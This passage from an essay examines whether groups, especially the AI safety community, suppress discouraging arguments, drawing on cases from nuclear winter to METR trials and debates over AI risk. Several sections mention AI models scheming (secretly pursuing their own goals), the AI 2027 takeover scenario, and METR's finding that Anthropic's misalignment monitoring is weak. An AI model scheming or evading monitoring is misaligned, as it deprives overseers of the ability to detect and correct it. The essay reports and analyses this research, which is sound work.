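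Silence also keeps people from learning what they would need to know to judge whether it was worth it. Van Nostrand argued that Soto couldn't weigh the harm to careless vegans against the harm to animals if nobody was allowed to talk about the vegans. Soto replied that Van Nostrand couldn't see the damage her posts did to people's ethics, which was also fair. But somebody could in principle run a survey to look for the damage he feared, while it is much harder to survey people about a problem they have never heard of.

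A group that has lost track of an objection will misdirect its work, as the AIDS prevention budget and the Manila floods suggest. The five researchers who each halved their estimate without telling anyone would cause the same problem in a safety organisation, because their colleagues would keep planning for the original risk.

The economist Roland Bénabou (2013) models how self-deception can spread from one person to another. In his model of groupthink, people can choose to ignore bad news about a joint project. If their colleagues also ignore it and keep putting effort into a failing plan, the truth becomes more unpleasant to face, so each person has more reason to ignore it. In a group where others respond sensibly to bad news, the truth is less painful and people accept it more readily. The model fits arguments that make the work seem hopeless, such as evidence that an organisation's main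 research plan can't work. It fits reassuring arguments less well, since most people would be glad to learn that they weren't about to die, though even they may dread the news if their job and friendships depend on the danger being real.

Nuclear winter is the exception among the four, because scientists publicly corrected the main claim within three years. The peace movement had many reasons to protect the claim, and some critics stayed silent. But Thompson and Schneider worked at a different institution from Sagan, had a better model and could publish in the same journal. Martin observed that most critics had no models of their own and could only criticize other people's, which made them easier for the theory's supporters to dismiss. A movement that wants to avoid fooling itself could pay a rival team to produce a separate estimate, instead of relying on members to question the official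 one.

### Scientists who understated the danger

Pressure within a group can also lead people to say too little. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes, O'Reilly and Oppenheimer, 2013) compared past forecasts with what had happened since. It found that climate scientists had underestimated several important changes, and found little sign of the alarmism that critics complain about. For example, the IPCC's best estimate in 2001 implied that the sea would at first rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

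Brysse and colleagues called this tendency "erring on the side of least drama" and traced it mainly to scientists' professional values. Scientists admire restraint and distrust strong emotion, so they ask for more evidence before publishing a dramatic result than a dull one. Opponents who call them alarmists add to the pressure. Another of their examples is the incomplete projections of sea level rise in the IPCC's 2007 report. Robert Keohane and colleagues discussed those projections as a problem of honest communication.

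The paper is a good reason not to assume that people who work on a danger always overstate it, although thirteen years of satellite data is a short record and global temperature had followed the projections fairly closely. An outsider can't correct for group pressure just by discounting everything the experts say, because their estimates may already be too low. For example, a coastal engineer who lowered the 2001 sea level estimate would have made it less accurate.

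No one had to plan this distortion. A rule against lying wouldn't have prevented it, and the scientists involved probably thought of themselves as careful.

### Silences that nobody discovered

We can't tell from these histories how often withholding an argument ends badly, because people write only about the cases that are discovered. Suppose 100 groups each withheld a discouraging argument, 20 of them were found out, and 15 of those 20 had done harm. A historian would see harm in three quarters of the known cases. The true share would be 15% if the other 80 groups did no harm, or 75% if 60 of them did harm that nobody traced to its cause, and the historian would have the same records either way.

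People who reveal that a group has kept quiet about something usually have a quarrel with the group as well. Seitz disliked the peace movement, Pielke and colleagues wanted more money for adaptation, and Van Nostrand had spent years arguing with vegans. These quarrels affect which cases become known and how bad they sound, though they don't make the critics wrong.

Successful efforts to withhold information do sometimes become public. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite absorbs few neutrons and so would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested graphite that wasn't pure enough, gave up on it, and depended on scarce heavy water instead. We know about this because Szilard and his colleagues were proud of it and told the story after the war. But the measurement was more like a virus's genome than a discouraging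 argument, and they were withholding it from enemies.

Someone who had successfully hidden a discouraging argument from donors would have little reason to admit it, since the donors would learn that they had been misled. A fairer sample would have to start with a list of campaigns chosen before anyone knew how they had turned out. Historians could then compare each campaign's private letters and minutes with what its members told the public.

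## What the AI safety field has done with discouraging arguments

Nobody has gone through the AI safety field's private letters and minutes. But its members argue at length online, so people who felt pressure to keep quiet have often said so publicly, and others have disputed their accounts. Safety organisations have also published several results that made their own warnings look weaker.

### A paper that some reviewers tried to stop

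In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer at Oxford and Luke Kemp at Cambridge criticised their field's most influential approach to studying existential risk for combining three unusual beliefs: that people should become something more than human, that we should maximise the total amount of well-being, and that the far future matters far more than the present. They pointed out that under the original definition of existential risk, a humanity that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, just as if a nuclear war had killed everyone. Cremer and Kemp called the study of global catastrophes vital and didn't object that the danger was small, but their argument might still discourage donors who give because they hold those three beliefs.

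In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer described how the paper was received. She and Kemp had reached version 28 after comments from more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they chose because they expected them to be sceptical. Some reviewers said the field already welcomed criticism. According to Cremer, the same people then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared the paper would offend major funders. She and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors. Other people thanked them privately, said they had reached similar conclusions, and asked not to be named.

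If Cremer's account is right, those reviewers attempted suppression. But she withheld their names to protect their privacy, and she said that she and Kemp didn't know whether the fear about funding was justified.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, replied that it pained him to hear this, and offered to fund other people to write in-depth criticism of the movement. Another reader, who disclosed that they were about to start a job at Open Philanthropy, doubted that anyone's funding had ever been at risk. Open Philanthropy had steadily funded Cremer's institute, which employed dozens of researchers, and seemed to have given Kemp's nothing since at least 2015, so it had no funding there to cut. The reader had also spent a lot of time looking for solid evidence of censorship in the movement and had found only vague accusations.

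Cremer mostly agreed with this reader. Her dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that they would not punish critics. But people with influence over junior researchers' jobs believed the funder would retaliate and acted on that belief, which worried her. A rich funder's existence can therefore silence people even if everyone who works there likes criticism. The fear of retaliation is understandable given the sums involved, since Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants for potential risks from AI by December 2021. MacAskill's offer, like the prizes that funders later gave for contrary essays, would help critics who are afraid of the funder but would do less for those who are afraid of their own boss.

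Critics can also be harmed in ways unrelated to grants. Under Cremer's post, a commenter told a thinly disguised story about a researcher who was really an activist and couldn't do original work. An anonymous reader called this character assassination. When the commenter asked for the reader's real name, the reader refused, having just seen how the commenter treated people who used theirs.

In early 2023, ten people published a long critique of effective altruism under a pseudonym, saying that critics risked their careers. When a researcher whose views were closer to the movement's mainstream doubted this, they answered that there would be few examples if fear stopped people from publishing. But examples would also be scarce if hardly anyone was afraid. The researcher replied that the critics had created much of their own evidence by hiding their names, and pointed to the essay on financial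 markets that later won a first prize from Open Philanthropy. Readers had praised that essay even though the researcher had never heard of its authors.

People who thought the field was too calm have complained about the same funder. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the author recalls Open Philanthropy staff saying that two reports represented the organization's views. As late as 2020, one put the median date for human-level AI 30 years away. The other put the risk from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Those views would supposedly decide whether the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work, got a grant, although MIRI thought the risk was much higher. This is one person's memory of a conversation, offered for correction. If it is accurate, researchers who wanted money in those years had reason to avoid sounding as worried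 as MIRI. Such pressure would lead researchers to withhold both the argument that alignment is hopeless and the argument that it is easy.

### Secrecy about timelines

Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher who wrote the dialogue about the puppy charity, argued publicly in 2019 that people had financial and political reasons to predict that advanced AI would arrive soon. She was suspicious of an organisation that expected it within 20 years but kept many of its reasons secret because it considered them too dangerous to publish. A colleague of hers called this a really good lie, because nobody could disprove it. Taylor also wrote that a respected person in the field had discouraged her from publishing on the technical arguments, because getting people to think them through might speed up AI development.

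That person may have been sincerely worried about an information hazard. But Taylor thought the technical case for short timelines was weak, so their advice would have silenced one of the few people who wanted to argue against it. Anyone who asks a sceptic to stay silent for safety reasons should notice when the silence also helps their own side of the argument.

Taylor wrote in *Occupational Infohazards* that MIRI's secrecy hid the information staff needed to judge whether the secrecy was necessary, and that colleagues discouraged her from talking to people who criticised MIRI's view of its own importance. MIRI also told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, and to go through an executive instead. One reader thought it sensible to keep ideas for building advanced AI off the public internet, but wrote that keeping them from colleagues "seems nuts".

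Taylor believes that this environment contributed to a psychotic break, though others in the community have explained it differently. Someone replying from MIRI thought she was truthfully reporting what she remembered. They also worried that their reply might deter other former employees from complaining, although an employer that doesn't answer its critics looks guilty.

Several readers thought Taylor had the pressures backwards. Many AI researchers had lived through funding crashes after earlier periods of hype, and they considered long timelines the respectable, scientific view. Six years later, one participant who had expected public enthusiasm for AI to collapse wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about its practical impact, and that the "AI boosters" had been right about the direction. Short timelines look even more plausible after events since then. The secrecy may therefore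 have protected a belief closer to the truth than Taylor's. Her complaint about the secrecy still holds, though, because outsiders in 2019 could not tell whether the secret reasons were good, or whether there were any.

People can discourage attention to a subject without keeping anything secret. The leader of PauseAI US, a group that lobbies and protests for a halt to the most advanced AI development, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* that the safety community spends too much time on forecasts. The essay argues that a strong plan works whenever advanced AI arrives, and that a plan every small update can upset is probably too fragile to pursue. It accepts that a good forecast can be worth making. Spending less time on forecasts is fair advice for someone who has decided to campaign for a pause. But a student choosing between a five-year doctorate and a job this summer needs to know whether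 advanced AI is 3 years away or 30, and would want to hear if the best estimate had changed.

### Why believers outnumber critics

A community can end up hearing mostly one side even if nobody withholds anything. In 2023 a forecaster who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 10% wrote about feeling uneasy with estimates of 80% or more. The essay's best argument was that people who hear the case for AI risk and find it absurd seldom become full-time critics of it, because they go and work on something else.

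Suppose 1,000 able people hear the case, and it convinces 50 of them. Twenty of the 50 take jobs working on AI risk, while only two of the other 950 care enough to spend years on a rebuttal. A newcomer then meets ten full-time believers for every full-time critic, although 95% of the people who considered the case rejected it. The believers will also have better replies because they have had more practice. One of the forecaster's colleagues compared them to Christian apologists, who can answer all the common objections, while most of their opponents haven't heard the answers.

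The forecaster had also felt pressure from friends. Some of them treated a reply by Soares as settling whether it was legitimate to estimate AI risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps, a method that tends to give low figures. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried about AI. The forecaster thought this was a bad sign, because separating people from their old friends makes them more likely to accept all sorts of beliefs, true or false. The forecaster acknowledged that the essay was partly a reaction to views encountered between 2016 and 2019 that perhaps nobody still held.

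A reader who shared MIRI's outlook replied that people in the field look for flaws in their own arguments much more than apologists do. The reader also thought that social pressure outside the field was stronger and pushed people to dismiss the risk, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction. This is probably true in most workplaces and social gatherings. But outside ridicule could make the selection effect worse, because people who laugh at an idea don't usually write careful objections to it, and their laughter may drive mildly worried people to spend time with very worried ones.

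Another reader, who worked for a careers advice organisation, explained their estimate of about 5%. They found the experts' arguments persuasive, settled on a number somewhat below the experts' figures, and then lowered it again to allow for these problems. They noticed that this discounting gives experts an incentive to exaggerate, because an expert who wants people to believe 20% has to say 40% if everyone halves the figure.

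*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is an academic study of this community from outside. It covers online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the same activities recruit people and produce the field's knowledge, and that recruitment and knowledge production help each other. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads a book about superintelligence, takes a job building language models, and spends evenings reading safety papers on the forums that shaped these choices. Such a student could go for years without meeting a well-informed critic, even if nobody deliberately kept critics away.

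The study describes how ideas spread and doesn't show that the ideas are wrong. Particle physicists also learn from each other, go to the same conferences and recruit each other's students. But experiments regularly correct physicists, and forecasts of AI catastrophe don't get regular corrections of this kind. The study also raises doubts about prizes for contrary essays. These prizes pay people to criticise, but the community chooses the judges and the question, and the prizes may turn its best critics into members.

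Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about existential risk avoided some of the faults of universities by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps also lost some of the strengths. One of those strengths is tenure, which lets professors keep their jobs and salaries even if they displease every funder in the field.

### The argument over a book title

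In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many safety researchers agreed that the danger was serious but thought the title was overstated. They had to decide whether to say so while the book was getting public attention.

*The title is reasonable* was a long defence of the book by someone less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares. Its author thought that if anyone built an AI able to outmanoeuvre humanity, there was about a 60% chance that everyone would die and about an 80% chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe. The author argued that Yudkowsky and Soares clearly believed their title, so they weren't dishonestly exaggerating. The author also argued that the book's claim was narrower than people assumed, because it covered only AI built with something like today's methods and understanding and didn't predict that this would happen soon.

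The author ended the essay by asking people to buy the book, to disagree where appropriate, and not to distance themselves from it awkwardly because they would have put things differently, unless the difference really mattered. They qualified the last request, saying they had written it at five in the morning and didn't stand by it firmly enough to make it the closing sentence. Elsewhere, they said it would be great if people with milder views argued for them publicly.

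With the hedge, the sentence is a reasonable request for a sense of proportion. Without it, the sentence could easily become a rule that allies keep their doubts to themselves, and one reader objected on those grounds. The reader didn't think it mattered much whether the title was reasonable, but wanted nobody to feel any pressure to avoid saying that the claim was unreasonable or that the book had failed to convince them.

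Neel Nanda, who studies the internals of AI models, publicly disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He took it to be claiming a chance of death above 98%, and thought nobody could justify that much confidence about something so complex. He thought a chance above 20% was far easier to defend and enough to support many of the same policies. He also thought that Yudkowsky and Soares were acting reasonably given their beliefs and that the book would probably do more good than harm. His comments show that a person can publicly reject a campaign's main claim without trying to undermine the campaign.

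Soares had complained elsewhere that people were quick to criticise overconfident alarm but not overconfident calm. One researcher replied that they tell people who are very worried about AI that even sloppy approaches to alignment have some chance of working, and tell people who merely find AI exciting that it is insanely dangerous. The researcher thought writers on a specialist forum could take points of agreement for granted if they mentioned them briefly, but accepted Soares's complaint when it came to writing for the general public.

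This is a good rule for choosing what to emphasise because it gives each audience the arguments it has heard least, whereas withholding discouraging arguments tends to give each audience more of what it already believes. The rule depends on the brief mention of agreement, because a journalist who finds only the forum post might take its writer for an optimist.

MacAskill was more critical of the book than Nanda. He thought the risk of an AI takeover was between 1% and 10%, and wanted people to pursue dozens of partial remedies. He feared that readers would conclude that only a decades-long global ban could save them, decide that it would never happen, and give up. He had recently tried to persuade someone who was rich enough to double all philanthropic spending on AI safety, but failed because this person thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, which they considered silly. MacAskill guessed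 that an article Yudkowsky had written for *Time* magazine was largely to blame.

He believed that an alarming message had already cost the field a lot of money and might spread defeatism, but he wrote that such effects shouldn't be a reason for anyone to mislead people about their views. When some people on Twitter suggested that worried people should unite rather than disagree, he called this "a bad road to go down". His position is consistent, because he treated the book's effects as a reason to argue against it, not as a reason for Yudkowsky and Soares to say something they didn't believe.

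The quarrel that followed was bad-tempered but useful. A MIRI supporter read MacAskill's short review and accused him of more or less telling governments to let a catastrophe happen. MacAskill denied this and listed several other misreadings. He had called the risk of a takeover "enormously important" in the review, and the supporter admitted thinking that this might be a polite way of saying a one-in-10,000 chance. After talking to another researcher, the supporter conceded that they had been overconfident and concluded that MacAskill seemed to agree with MIRI on most of what it cared about, such as monitoring the computing power that AI companies use. MacAskill conceded that readers who didn't know his other work might have missed how worried he was.

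If MacAskill had kept quiet for the sake of unity, MIRI's supporters would have gone on misunderstanding him without anyone noticing. He could also have avoided much of the trouble by including his estimate of 1% to 10% in the review.

### Reassuring results from safety organisations

METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI models could be dangerous, studies the risk that AI might speed up AI research and leave people little time to react. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial to see how much AI tools helped 16 experienced programmers with 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by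 20%.

The finding surprised nearly everyone, and people who thought AI was overrated soon began citing it often. METR had warned against using it as evidence for that view, since the trial covered only a few programmers, one kind of work and the tools available over a few months. Still, METR published the result under its own name within a few months. A group that cared only about keeping people worried could have quietly run another trial instead.

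METR ran another trial later in 2025, but said in February 2026 that the new data were unreliable. Many programmers now refused to do some of their tasks without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helped most. The raw figures suggested that programmers from the first trial had become about 18% faster with AI and new recruits about 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. METR thought the real gain was probably larger. Anyone who still quotes the first trial's 19% slowdown as a fact about current AI is therefore using a result that METR has since updated. If METR had hidden the first trial, its account of the second would be much harder to trust.

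Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, have criticised the evidence for AI scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on scheming, one of the field's main worries, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee called Washoe became famous for signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Another, Nim Chimpsky, seemed to make sentences, but his trainer later studied the recordings and found that he was mostly copying his teachers.

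Summerfield and colleagues thought that scheming research was repeating the ape researchers' mistakes by relying on striking anecdotes, often omitting proper comparison conditions, and describing models in terms of human wishes and intentions without enough reason. They added that a small, close-knit group who already expected dangerous AI had written most of the papers, which made groupthink more likely. They still thought scheming was worth studying, and wanted people to study it better. Such criticism can reduce a legislator's concern in the short term but make later warnings more credible.

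The AI 2027 forecasters had a harder time conveying their good news. Their scenario, published in April 2025, described AI taking over its own development in 2027, with human extinction as one of two endings. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks. The forecasters considered 2027 roughly the most likely year, but readers who saw only the title couldn't know that their median estimates were later. One sceptic, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, imagined gloating at Christmas 2027 about having been right. Someone who was apparently one of the forecasters replied that they all agreed timelines were longer than 2027.

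By the end of 2025 the forecasters had moved their dates back by some years. Newspapers reported that a leading expert had postponed the possible destruction of humanity, and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, suggested that a forecast called AI 2027 needed a new name. Within weeks, people with real influence over policy were using an honest update against the forecasters, which is exactly what defenders of withholding predict.

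The forecasters were partly to blame for this, because they chose a title that sounded firmer than their estimates, but they kept publishing. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo (2026) brought the dates forward again and reminded readers in the subtitle that the team had promised to update in both directions. Opponents can easily mock one change of mind, but they will find it harder to call someone a propagandist who has publicly moved the date later and then earlier as the evidence changed.

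METR's October 2026 review of part of Anthropic's risk report is the most delicate of these cases because its main conclusion is reassuring but most of its reasoning isn't. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing a catastrophe through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

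A company lobbyist could truthfully tell a senator that independent experts agree the risk is low. METR could have made this harder by listing only the faults and giving no overall judgement. Instead, it gave its judgement and the reason for it, from which the senator could learn that the reassurance will stop holding as models improve. Neither the judgement nor the faults alone would have shown this. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In this case the omitted information was alarming, and the safety group drew attention to the omission.

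### How much withholding goes on

The evidence of pressure and the evidence of openness mostly concern different people. METR and the AI Security Institute exist to measure things, so an unexpected result does them little harm and may improve their reputation. None of their reports suggested that the world needed less safety work. Cremer and Kemp, two academics, told their own field that its foundations were weak, and they met much more resistance. Someone who argued that the field is twice as big as it should be would be in Cremer and Kemp's position rather than METR's.

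Most accounts of pressure to stay quiet come from people who felt it, and they seldom say who applied it. None describes a funder cancelling a grant because of a discouraging argument. Because these people all eventually spoke up, their accounts can't show how many others gave in. A list of published good news also can't show how much remains unpublished.

A survey could estimate how common withholding is without asking anyone to confess. Each safety researcher would toss a coin in private. Those who got heads would answer "yes", and those who got tails would say truthfully whether they had withheld a discouraging argument in the past year. Nobody reading the answers could tell whether a particular "yes" was an admission. If 120 out of 200 researchers said "yes", about 100 of those answers would come from people who got heads, and the other 20 from the 100 or so who got tails. That would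 suggest that around 20% had withheld an argument, though with only 200 people the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 34%.
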